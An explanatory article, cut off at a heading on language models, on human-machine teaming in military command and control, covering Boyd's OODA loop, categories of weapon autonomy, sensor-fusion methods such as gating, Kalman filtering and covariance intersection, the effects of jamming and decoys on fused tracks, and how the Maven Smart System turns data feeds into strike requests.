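# Human-machine teaming in military command and control: sensor fusion, decision support and the idea of the centaur

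## Command and control, and what counts as a human-machine team

Human-machine teaming in military command and control is the sharing of work between people and software to direct armed forces. The software merges reports from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield and increasingly proposes actions, while a person makes the decisions. Armed forces have relied on computers for parts of this work since the Cold War. Software that interprets information and proposes actions is newer, and it has brought the claim, known as the "centaur" idea, that a human directing a machine will outperform either one alone.

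Command and control, which is much older than computers, is the exercise of authority over forces. It involves learning the situation, deciding, giving orders and tracking how they are carried out. The official US definition, given in NIST's glossary entry *Command and Control*, also includes the staff, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures that a commander uses to plan and direct an operation. It covers both a general's headquarters and a corporal's radio report.

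"Control" has more than one meaning in command and control. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *Command and Control* (1996) treats it as feedback, in which orders go out, news of their effect comes back, and the commander can see and correct the gap between the aim and the situation. Most people instead picture control as something a senior imposes on a junior. Australian doctrine distinguishes command from control differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version in which command carries responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate does. A promise of "human control" of a weapon is therefore ambiguous, and the difference matters because a commander can be fully answerable for a strike while receiving no live news of it.

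### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a drone flying over a wooded road at dusk films a long vehicle under the trees. It may be a missile launcher.

Collecting video and a position with a camera is easier than interpreting the video, which a person or software must do next. A long truck with a cylinder on its back could be a launcher, a fuel tanker or a decoy. The Marine Corps manual sorts information into four ascending grades. Raw data are the signal from the camera. Processed data might be a clear still image with a grid reference. An analyst has knowledge after checking the image against other reports and concluding that the truck is probably a launcher. Understanding would mean grasping that the truck is there because an airfield has just come within its range, and that it will probably fire tonight.

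The commander then decides whether to have an aircraft strike at once, send a second drone for a closer look, or wait to see whether the truck leads to others. The decision may have to account for a farmhouse beside the road. The commander's choice becomes an order with a target, a place, a time and limits on what the crew may do. The next step is to assess whether the weapon hit, whether the truck was a launcher, and what the enemy has done since. The answers become new reports, and the sequence starts again.

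Reducing uncertainty takes time, and the manual treats the tension between the two as the fundamental challenge of command and control. A second drone would reduce the doubt about the truck, but it might need twenty minutes, during which the truck may drive off and the first drone's report will go out of date. More observation will not remove every doubt. The staff can be sure that they have found a launcher and still not know what the enemy means to do with it.

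### Boyd's loop, and the trouble with "orient"

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, reduced this sequence to four words: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing is taking in information, orienting is working out what it means, deciding is choosing a response, and acting is giving the order and seeing it through. The action changes the situation, so the cycle, known as the OODA loop, begins again. Its best-known lesson is that if one side completes the loop faster than the other, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, and falls further behind with each cycle. Only relative speed matters, and the Marine Corps manual adds that a small advantage, repeated, can be enough.

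Boyd's own later version of the loop gives less support than the four-word version to the idea that computers should win because they are fast, which appeals to people who sell or buy software. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) returns to the later version and finds that it puts the most weight on "orient". For Boyd, orientation was a product of inheritance, culture, past experience and present circumstances, and it shaped the other three steps, including what people looked for. An army that triples its drone video has sped up observation, but it also has three times as much video to interpret during orientation.

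A side that understands the situation better can beat one with a faster decision loop. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical contest in which side B has the faster loop, but side A can follow how B is interpreting events and B cannot do the same to A. A therefore sets the pace and holds the initiative. Speed still matters, because B might recover if A fails to press its advantage.

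The Marine Corps manual calls judgement a purely human skill, beyond any current artificial intelligence. That sentence dates from 1996, but a 2018 edit changed only gendered wording, and the Marine Corps still lists the manual as current. *Automating the OODA loop* makes a fuller case for limits on how much of orienting a machine can do. Machine learning generalises from past examples, but war supplies few good ones, and an enemy has every reason to make the next case unlike the last. Software that optimises a fixed goal also cannot weigh mercy or political purpose against that goal.

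The 2022 argument is partly out of date. It addresses narrow systems trained on fixed datasets, but general-purpose models now take on unfamiliar problems in plain language. It also rests more on theories of complex systems than on trials of command software. Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argued nearly the reverse in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, even before the latest general-purpose models appeared. Hinote expects machines to connect data held in separate staff sections, to notice changed conditions well before people do, and to be less bound by doctrine.

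A weaker form of the objection still holds. Software may well recognise the truck sooner than an analyst, but it must still wait for facts that nobody has yet collected, and its speed does not protect it from a good decoy. Deciding how much danger to the farmhouse is acceptable is a different kind of task, because somebody has to answer for the result. "Orient" includes all of this work, and speeding up one part does not speed up the rest.

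Critics also find the loop itself too simple, too focused on speed, hard to falsify, and of little use outside air combat, for instance in an insurgency or a nuclear crisis. Its defenders reply that Boyd offered an analogy for how commanders think and adapt, not a tested theory. That defence seems reasonable, but an analogy cannot prove that a faster headquarters wins.

### Four kinds of system

Using "military AI" for things that do quite different jobs causes much confusion in this subject. The example of the truck under the trees helps to separate them.

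| Kind of system | What it does with the truck | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that displays | Puts the image and position on a map | Interpreting, choosing, ordering |
| A tool that recommends (a decision-support system) | Labels it a likely launcher, ranks it against other targets, proposes an aircraft | Accepting, changing or rejecting the proposal |
| A system that acts under supervision | Selects the truck and attacks it while an operator watches | Stopping the attack in time |
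| An autonomous weapon with no supervisor | Searches the area, finds the truck and attacks it | Deciding beforehand whether, where and when to release it |

The last two overlap in official language. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls a weapon system autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition expressly includes weapons with an operator supervising them, although in everyday use "autonomous weapon" suggests that nobody is watching.

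A system with a human "in the loop" cannot act without that person's approval, while a system with a human "on the loop" acts unless the person stops it. If the radio link to the person fails, the first system will not fire, but the second will go ahead unless its designers have provided otherwise.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "on the loop" to the directive's operator-supervised weapons. It matches "in the loop" roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself onto a truck the operator chose is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. The Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 are harder to classify. They could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, pick out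 targets by computer vision and detonate on their own, but operators had still chosen the final target groups on their screens.

Which label applies depends on how a machine is used as well as what it can do. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can run a whole mission unless the operator steps in. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A change in the rules for its use could move the same aircraft from one category to the other. Full autonomy is not new. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars without help in the early 1990s, and *Just Security* suggests that it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can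 also find and attack targets without help.

An operator's approval can also become less meaningful after it is given. *Just Security* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A person selected the formation, but nobody has judged whether the tank now in view belonged to it. US policy leaves room for such cases. The Department of Defense calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement.

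### How a tool that fires nothing can shape a strike

Even a display can push people towards a decision. The Marine Corps manual opens with a short story in which a battalion commander follows the platoons as green symbols on a screen. The commander orders one of them up a small valley because it looks like a perfect approach on the map. The map doesn't show that the valley is full of thorn bushes, and the platoon has already spotted a better route. The story is fiction written to teach a lesson, but it is plausible.

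A tool that recommends targets has more influence over the commander's decision. Suppose it sifts forty possible targets and shows the commander the top five. A truck is ranked second and labelled "launcher, 85 per cent", with no mention that it might be a fuel tanker. The commander approves the strike. Formally, there is a human in the loop and the machine fires nothing, but the software has determined which targets the commander considers and what information appears with them.

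*Automating the OODA loop* draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell to argue that software gains a kind of power over what decision-makers can think about when it selects what they see without disclosing what it rejected. The article then asks how much more human agency there is in a decision made this way than in one the machine carries out alone. Hepworth and colleagues are less concerned. They accept that a system which only displays information can influence a decision, but say that so can every other piece of information a person assesses. A human intelligence officer also leaves things out, so they have a point, and influence is a poor test. It seems more useful to ask whether the commander can find out what the tool dropped, and whether there is time to do so before deciding.

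The definitions in the Pentagon's directive were written for weapons and barely cover this kind of software. *Just Security* finds it unclear where AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders would fit. This already matters in practice because AI has automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon is fired in the war in Iran. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for fusing intelligence on a map and moving from detection to strike, is used for such steps. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

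### What makes it a team

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software so that each depends on the other's work. This mutual dependence separates it from plain automation. A guided missile corrects its course too quickly for a person to take part, so a computer does the whole job. That is useful automation, but it does not make the missile and its distant operator a team. In the truck example, the software depends on people to set its priorities and catch its mistakes, while the commander depends on the software to find the truck in thousands of hours of video.

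One person steering several drones is a different arrangement, although the terminology obscures this. Hepworth and colleagues note that writers often use "human-machine teaming" and "manned-unmanned teaming" as synonyms, and the second term commonly refers to crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together. If an operator sends six drones to six points on a map and watches six video feeds, the drones only supply images and the operator does all the interpretation. Once the drones' software selects which sightings to report, the operator's judgement starts to depend on that selection, and the arrangement becomes a team in the stricter sense.

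The word "team" implies too much in one respect. Soldiers in a team trust each other, whereas Hepworth and colleagues observe that a commander can come to have confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine cannot return that confidence. The word is safest as a description of how the work is divided.

Hinote proposes one such split. People would decide whether to go to war and set the terms for lethal force, including the place, the period and the permitted targets. Machines would identify the targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto, an arrangement usually described as having people "on the loop". People and machines would choose strategy together. People would also have to notice when the algorithms drift from the commander's intent and correct them during the fighting, which Hinote calls being "inside the loop". These are hypotheses, and Hinote expects some to prove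 wrong. Correcting the algorithms during combat would be very demanding, since people would have to spot errors in a process they had adopted because it ran faster than they could.

Armed forces want human-machine teams because their sensors produce more data than any staff can read, and the enemy may act while they are still reading. Whether software relieves that pressure or only moves it elsewhere depends on what the machine detects, what it recommends, and who decides.

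## Sensor fusion: how separate reports become one track

A headquarters may receive reports of the same truck from a drone, a radar and a foot patrol, and the three reports will rarely agree. Sensor fusion combines them into a track, the system's running record of one object with its estimated identity, position and motion. A commander's screen usually shows the track but not the reports behind it.

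Combining sensors helps because they have different weaknesses. Radar, for example, measures distance well and sideways position less well, while a camera gives an accurate direction but a poor distance (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Together they locate an object better than either does alone. Two sensors that measure the same thing can also check each other, and one can carry on if the other fails. Sensor fusion has civilian uses too, and Hall and Llinas's tutorial *An introduction to multisensor data fusion* (1997) already listed medical diagnosis and machinery monitoring among them.

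### A common clock and a common map

Suppose the truck leaves the trees and drives along the road, where a drone's camera and a ground radar both pick it up. The camera gives a direction from the drone, and the radar gives a distance and bearing from its own mast. To compare them, the software must convert both into the same coordinates, using each sensor's position and orientation. A one-degree error in the camera's mounting shifts the calculated position of an object 10 km away by about 175 m. Sensors need repeated calibration because temperature, wear and firmware updates shift their settings. The software can also estimate a sensor's error along with the truck's position, so that a constant offset is not mistaken for movement.

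Timing causes similar trouble. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar message that arrives 30 milliseconds after the radar took the measurement. If the software uses the arrival time, it records the object's position from 30 milliseconds ago as its present position. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, the error is 7.5 m, which hardly matters. But if a congested data link delays the message by ten seconds, the error is 2.5 km, and the software may record two aircraft instead of one.

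Fusion software can handle late reports if every report is stamped with its time of measurement and the software keeps a short history of the track. When a late report arrives, the software goes back to the time of measurement, inserts the report and recalculates everything since. A report older than the stored history has to be thrown away or used with a much larger margin of error. This method doesn't work if the sender passes on only the time of transmission.

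### Which report belongs to which object

A radar return does not identify the vehicle it came from, and a road may carry twenty vehicles. Before the software can use a report to update a track, it must match the report to the track, a step known as association.

It begins by ruling out the impossible. For each track the software predicts where the next report should fall, then measures how far the actual report lies from that prediction, relative to the error it expects. In one dimension the test is

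d² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

where z is the reported position, x the predicted one, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of the size of a typical error.) If d² exceeds a threshold, the report falls outside the "gate" and the software does not consider it for that track. A threshold of 6.63 lets through 99 per cent of genuine matches when there is one measurement, and for a radar that reports both distance and bearing the figure is 9.21. In dense traffic, according to Gammelli and colleagues, gating can cut the candidates for each track from dozens to a handful.

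Several reports may still fall inside one gate, or one report inside several. The simplest method pairs reports with tracks so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It is fast, but it keeps only one set of pairings even when another is almost as good. Joint probabilistic data association updates each track with a weighted mixture of all the plausible reports, and widens the track's margin of error when they point to different places. Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the choice by keeping several competing histories and dropping the unlikely ones as more reports arrive. Both of these methods need more computation, and with multiple-hypothesis tracking, operators also have to wait before they can be confident which vehicle is which.

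A wrong match can do lasting damage. If the launcher overtakes a fuel tanker under a bridge and the software swaps them, the tanker's track now carries the label "launcher" and the evidence for it. Later sightings of the tanker keep the mislabelled track active and precise. Blending can instead pull the tracks of two neighbouring objects together until they merge. The developers of ARTAS, a tracking system that air traffic controllers use in 43 European states, changed its association method to avoid this, according to a 2023 article in *Perspectives on Information Fusion*, the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion.

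The software also starts and deletes tracks. It usually starts one only after several consecutive or nearly consecutive reports that match no existing track, because otherwise every stray echo would appear as a vehicle. When an existing track receives no report, the software moves it forward along its expected path, increases its margin of error and deletes it after a time limit. A symbol may therefore keep moving across the screen when no sensor has detected the vehicle for a while.

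### Updating the estimate

Once a report has a track, the software must work out how far to move the track towards it. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. In one dimension, for a truck on a road at a known speed v, the two steps are:

- Predict: x⁻ = x + vt, and P⁻ = P + Q
- Correct: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), then x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻), and P = (1 − K)P⁻

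Here t is the time since the last update, the minus sign marks a prediction, and Q is the uncertainty added because the truck may brake or speed up. The gain, K, is the fraction of the gap between prediction and report that the filter closes. It is near zero when the sensor is much less accurate than the prediction and near one when the sensor is much more accurate.

For example, a camera report puts the truck 10,000 m along the road from a bridge, with a standard deviation of 50 m, and a radar report puts it at 10,080 m, with a standard deviation of 100 m. The gate test gives 6,400 / 12,500, or about 0.5, so the reports easily pass as the same truck. The gain is 2,500 / 12,500 = 0.2, so the filter moves the estimate a fifth of the way across the 80 m gap, to 10,016 m. The variance falls from 2,500 to 2,000, which reduces the standard deviation to about 45 m.

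Weighting each report by the inverse of its variance gives the same answer. The camera's standard deviation is half the radar's, so it gets four times the weight: 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 10,080 = 10,016. The fused error is smaller than the camera's own, even though the radar is only half as precise. The improvement is small, though, and in practice a poor second sensor may be useful mainly for showing when the good one has failed.

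Ten seconds later the truck, driving at 10 metres per second, should be at 10,116 m. If its possible changes of speed add 1,600 to the variance, the standard deviation of this prediction is 60 m. The camera now reports 10,130 m, still with a standard deviation of 50 m. This time the gain is 0.59, because the prediction is now less certain than the camera's report, and the filter moves the track to 10,124 m with a standard deviation of 38 m.

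The filter's margin of error is reliable only if the sensors' errors are independent and someone has set their sizes correctly. It also depends on how the target is assumed to move. When an aircraft turns sharply, a filter designed for straight flight lags behind, and the turn can look like a false reading at first. An air traffic tracking system described in an ISIF paper runs four Kalman filters side by side, one each for steady flight, a change of speed, a left turn and a right turn, and blends the results according to how well each fits the reports. This works well for airliners, but a drone pilot trying to avoid being tracked is less likely to keep to those four kinds of movement.

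### Deciding what the object is

A contact's identity is a category rather than a number on a scale like its position, so the software uses a different calculation for it, based on Bayes' rule. The software starts with the odds that the contact is hostile before the new evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a hostile contact would produce this report than a harmless one would.

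Suppose the prior probability that a contact is hostile is 0.2, or odds of 0.25 to 1. A sensor then detects a signature that 80 per cent of hostile contacts and 20 per cent of others produce, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

The prior matters as much as the sensors. On a road where only one contact in fifty is hostile, the same two reports would give a probability of about 0.25. A label of "hostile, 80 per cent" therefore depends on somebody's judgement of how common hostile contacts are, and that judgement may date from last week or come from another sector. Mistakes at this step can kill people, as in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down.

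### Counting the same report twice

The figure of 0.80 is correct only if the second report contains new information. If it just repeats the first, the odds are still 1 to 1 and the probability is still 0.50.

Repetition is easy to miss on a military network. A drone unit sends its sighting to a brigade, which adds it to a track and shares the track with a neighbouring brigade. The neighbour combines the track with its own picture and sends the result back under its own name. If the first brigade's software treats this as fresh evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at a probability of 0.80, even though the drone has looked only once. Another trip round the loop raises it to 0.94. Repetition also makes the position seem more precise than it is. Four copies of the camera's report, treated as independent measurements, would shrink its 50 m standard deviation to 25 m.

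Echoes of this kind are one way for two tracks to share an error. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) lists two others. The stations may have started from the same initial estimate, or they may be following an object whose unpredictable movements cause the same error in all their estimates. If two headquarters both assume that the truck will keep a steady speed and it brakes, both tracks will run ahead of it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

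Some networks can avoid the problem by sending only what is new. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, two drones follow one target and each transmits only the information its latest measurements added. A ground station that adds these increments to a common starting estimate gets exactly the result it would have got from the raw measurements. But everyone has to agree on the starting estimate, which is hard to arrange between services or allies with different equipment. Radtke and colleagues have each station send a record of its shared errors along with its track. The record grows with every time step, so they keep only a recent window in full and replace the rest with a cautious upper limit.

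When nobody knows how much two tracks have in common, the usual remedy is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997. In one dimension it combines the variances P₁ and P₂ as

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

with w between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion adds both terms at full strength. Here the weights sum to one, so two copies of the same estimate produce that estimate again, with no gain in confidence. The result does not overstate its accuracy whatever the hidden overlap, provided that each incoming track had an honest margin of error to begin with.

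Covariance intersection protects against double counting, but it can leave out useful information. In the truck example, choosing w to minimize the variance puts all the weight on the camera, so the radar contributes nothing and the answer is 10,000 m with a standard deviation of 50 m. The method does better when the sources have different strengths. For example, a radar track might be accurate to 20 m in distance and 200 m sideways, and a camera track might have those figures reversed. If the two are independent, ordinary fusion gives about 20 m in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 28 m, which is still far better overall than either track alone.

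Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that when the overlap between two estimates is completely unknown, no method can guarantee a tighter error bound than covariance intersection, although this need not hold for three or more. Real tracks are seldom copies of each other, and *State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method as pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated and ignores any independent information they contain. Engineers still use it, as in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), where drones over the sea share their position estimates and merge them this way because their views overlap and they relay each other's data.

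A similar rule for identity would average the two sources' log odds. Two sources that each report 0.50 would then produce 0.50, which is right if one is repeating the other. If the sources were independent, the operator would see 0.50 when the evidence supports 0.80. That caution is dangerous for an air defence crew with a missile inbound, so it is better to trace where reports came from than to assume that none are independent.

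### Raw data or finished tracks

Much of this difficulty disappears if every sensor sends its raw data to one place. A single computer can then count each measurement once, check it against the rest of the data and return to it if a mistake is found. It can also detect things that no sensor would report alone. Two radars may each discard an echo as too faint to count as a detection, but a computer with both signals might detect that they coincide.

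Centralising fusion is difficult in practice because raw video and radar signals need far more bandwidth than a battlefield radio link offers, and an enemy who destroys the central computer deprives everyone of the fused picture. Sending tracks instead takes very little bandwidth, but the recipient cannot undo earlier errors. If the drone's software has confused the tanker with the launcher, the brigade receives a track that looks sound but is wrong.

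The common compromise is to fuse raw or lightly processed data within one vehicle or aircraft, as the F-35 does for its pilot, and to share tracks with everyone else. Gammelli and colleagues add that a shared track should carry its uncertainty and time of measurement. The receiver needs the uncertainty to weight the track and the measurement time to place it in time. This matters most for software that draws on many organisations at once, such as the Maven Smart System.

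### From objects to threats

So far the calculation has concerned one object at a time, but a commander wants to know what a group of objects is doing. The usual map of the whole problem is the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body that set up a data fusion group in 1985, according to White's *Data Fusion Group Perspective*. In 1999 Steinberg, Bowman and White revised the model, adding a level for signals and widening it beyond tactical warfare. With later changes, the levels look like this:

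| Level | What the system estimates | In the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A warm, rectangular patch in the video |
| 1 | Individual objects | A truck at 10,016 m, probably a launcher |
| 2 | Situations, meaning relations between objects | It is travelling with a radar vehicle and a loader, as part of a missile battery |
| 3 | Outcomes, including threats | The battery could fire on the airfield tonight |
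| 4 | The system's own performance | The drone's camera has drifted out of alignment |

The model's creators, looking back for ISIF, warn against reading the numbered levels as a fixed sequence, because information can also flow from higher levels to lower ones. For example, knowing that a battery is moving (Level 2) makes it more likely that the blurred truck is a launcher (Level 1). They also admit of the original scheme, "We made it up." Other naming schemes have since appeared, and Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten in use at once. Depending on the scheme, "Level 2" may mean situation assessment, the fusion of features or the fusion of decisions, so a buyer learns little from hearing that a product performs "Level 2 fusion".

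The upper levels are harder. A truck obeys physics, so a motion model can predict its movement for a few seconds, and engineers can test a tracker by driving a truck with a satellite receiver down a road and comparing the track with the receiver's positions. No instrument measures whether a battery intends to fire. Its commander may not have decided yet, and may change plans on learning that a drone is overhead. The number of possible groupings also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Forty vehicles form 780 pairs, and any subset of the forty might be a unit. The analysis of force structure, which Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places at Level 2, also depends on tracks that may already contain swapped identities or phantom vehicles.

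The model's creators argue that numerical methods can also estimate relations and situations. They therefore object to one common account of the divide, in which the lower levels handle numbers and the upper ones handle symbols such as threats and goals, as unnecessarily constraining. Their objection has merit. The scarcity of ways to check an answer seems a bigger obstacle than the kind of mathematics, and a better algorithm does not remove it.

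### What machine learning changes

In fusion, machine learning is mostly used to replace parts of the classical chain. Modern trackers, for example, often add a learned measure of appearance to the distance they use to match reports to tracks. Two people whose paths cross are hard to tell apart by motion alone, but the colour and texture of their clothes may keep their tracks separate.

In *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*, Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard detector, which picks objects out of the raw radar signal, with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Waves produce spiky, shifting echoes that hide small boats, and the standard detector copes by comparing each patch of sea with the average of its neighbours. The researchers fed each detector's output to the same classical tracker, and the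 transformer led to better tracking in every case they tried. However, the radar data were simulated, the three targets stayed well apart, and the network had trained on targets of the same three strengths as those in the test. The result shows that a learned detector can find faint objects in clutter like that in its training data, but not how well one would work in a crowded strait or against an unfamiliar jammer.

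Association is a more delicate job to hand over to a learned model. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) used a transformer to score which detections belong together and left the position update to a Kalman filter. It tracked tiny particles rather than military targets, but the matching problem is the same. In heavy noise, the hybrid outperformed classical methods, which degrade there. But in one test with few particles, classical multiple-hypothesis tracking did better, scoring 0.92 against the hybrid's 0.78 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. Learning seems to help more when the noise is harder to model.

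Keeping the Kalman filter in the chain also lets an engineer inspect its gain and margin of error after a mistake and find out which report moved the track. A network that goes straight from sensor signals to a conclusion such as "missile battery preparing to fire" might be more accurate, but it would produce no intermediate tracks for a person to check.

### Jamming and deception

The calculation is based on random errors, but an enemy can cause errors deliberately. Jamming, the cruder method, floods a radar with noise, and the right response is to raise the radar's stated variance. If its standard deviation rises from 100 m to 400 m, its weight in the truck example falls from 20 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The track then depends almost entirely on the camera, and the screen may look much the same even though the radar no longer provides a useful check on the camera.

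Some systems make this adjustment automatically. In one example from Gammelli and colleagues, a camera in a rainstorm keeps failing the gate test, so the filter reduces its weight and relies more on radar until the weather clears. That is sensible in rain, but an opponent who understands the rule could jam the accurate sensor and feed false signals to the other one, and the filter would then give more weight to the false signals.

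A jammer can also stay inside the gate by moving the track gradually. Suppose it sends the radar false echoes that always place the truck 80 m ahead of its predicted position, and the gain holds steady at 0.2. Each report passes the test with a score of 0.5 and moves the track another 16 m from the truth. At one report a second, the track is off by nearly a kilometre after a minute. A check on single reports misses this, but software can catch it by averaging each sensor's errors over time, because random errors would not all point the same way.

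Decoys can make a fused identification wrong. In the earlier example, the truck has a prior probability of 0.2 of being a launcher, and two sensors each flag 80 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of other trucks. If both sensors flag the truck, the probability rises to 0.80. But if half of the other trucks are decoys that trigger each sensor as often as a launcher does, both sensors will flag 64 per cent of launchers and 34 per cent of other trucks. The combined likelihood ratio then drops from 16 to about 1.9, and the probability that the truck is a launcher is 0.32. Software that does not account for the decoys will still display 0.80. Adding more sensors of the same kind will not help much, since a good decoy fools them all for the same reason. A different kind of evidence, such as the radio traffic of a real crew, would help more.

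### The disagreement that disappears

With the ordinary fusion formula, the fused margin of error depends on the sensors' assumed precision, not on how far apart their reports are. If the radar reported 10,250 m instead of 10,080 m, the report would still pass the 99 per cent gate, with a score of 5.0 against a limit of 6.63. The filter would move the track to 10,050 m but leave the standard deviation at 45 m, the same as if the camera and radar reports had matched to the metre.

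An analyst who saw both reports might ask why they were 250 m apart. The radar may have slipped out of alignment, or its report may be stale. There may also be two trucks, one following the other, in which case the fused position may be an empty stretch of road between them. If the gap had been 400 m, the report would have failed the gate, and the software would have discarded it or started another track.

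Combining identity reports loses information in the same way. Suppose the prior probability that a contact is hostile is 0.2. Two sensors that each mildly favour "hostile", with likelihood ratios of 4, raise it to 0.80. So do one sensor that strongly favours "hostile", with a ratio of 64, and another that points the other way, with a ratio of one quarter. The screen shows the same label in both cases, though most commanders would want a second look when the sensors disagree and might not when they agree.

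Fusion is meant to discard detail, and a screen that showed every report would again give the staff more data than they could handle. But large disagreements between reports are few and often mean that something is wrong. The software already scores each disagreement when it applies the gate, giving 0.5 for the 80 m gap and 5.0 for the 250 m gap. It would take little extra work to mark the tracks with high scores and let the operator open the reports behind them.

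## The common operational picture and the software that builds it

Tracks are of limited use until people in different places can see them. A common operational picture is a shared display of friendly, enemy and civilian objects that several headquarters use at once. Each headquarters once kept its own map with pins and grease pencil. Software now draws the map from live feeds and sends every change across the network. If a brigade's drone finds the missile launcher again after dark, the air headquarters that might bomb it can watch the same moving symbol as the brigade.

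### The same symbols, read differently

Headquarters that share a display can still interpret it differently. Suppose the launcher, a radar vehicle and a loader appear on the map, driving away from the front. Staff at the air headquarters conclude that the battery has fired its missiles and is leaving, so they move it down their list. Staff at the nearest brigade know that their own artillery cut the direct road an hour earlier, so they conclude that the battery is taking a detour to a new firing position. Both headquarters see the same accurate symbols but interpret them using different knowledge, and the map records neither conclusion.

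Empty areas on the map are also ambiguous. If a valley has no enemy symbols, a drone may have searched it thoroughly, or nobody may have looked at it. The officer who sent the drones knows which, but an officer two levels up cannot tell from the map.

The displays may also differ. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US military's Maven Smart System restricts data and adjusts the screen according to the user's role and security clearance. This helped NATO members join an American exercise in 2023 without access to everything the United States knew, but it also means an allied officer might see a launcher without the radio intercept that identified it. However good the map is, commanders therefore still have to tell each other what they think the enemy is doing and what they plan to do about it.

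### From data feed to strike request

The fullest public account of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, officials' remarks and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the system, so it describes Maven's functions well but is a weaker guide to its performance.

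The process starts with data feeds. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, a figure CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Relevant feeds include drone video, satellite images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many of the platforms that produce them use their own data formats. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures sound more like an experienced officer's estimates than measurements, but they describe the problem the software is meant to solve.

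Computer-vision models then search the imagery for objects of interest, because there is too much of it for people to review unaided. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. When a model finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

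This human check catches false detections better than missed ones. Suppose a model draws boxes around 70 of the 100 military vehicles in a day's video, and also around 30 farm trucks. An analyst who reviews every box can remove the farm trucks. The other 30 military vehicles stay off the map unless somebody watches the raw video, which is the work the software is supposed to spare people.

In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, and it did worse in terrain unlike the deserts that dominated its training data. CSIS reports that its performance has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy figures. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers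 to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

Once an analyst has confirmed a target, Maven's recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it. The user compares them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and the order depends on which measure comes first. Sorting by time to strike would put a jet six minutes away with little fuel ahead of a drone fifteen minutes away that can circle for hours. Sorting by endurance would put the drone first, and it might be the better choice if someone needs to watch the target before deciding.

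CSIS writes that the user can then order the strike and follow its effects through the same feeds. In the version that the XVIII Airborne Corps used, according to Probasco, the software passes a request up the chain of command for approval. Both versions combine steps that were once done in separate programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had once taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the official count was "six, eight, ten".

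### What language models add

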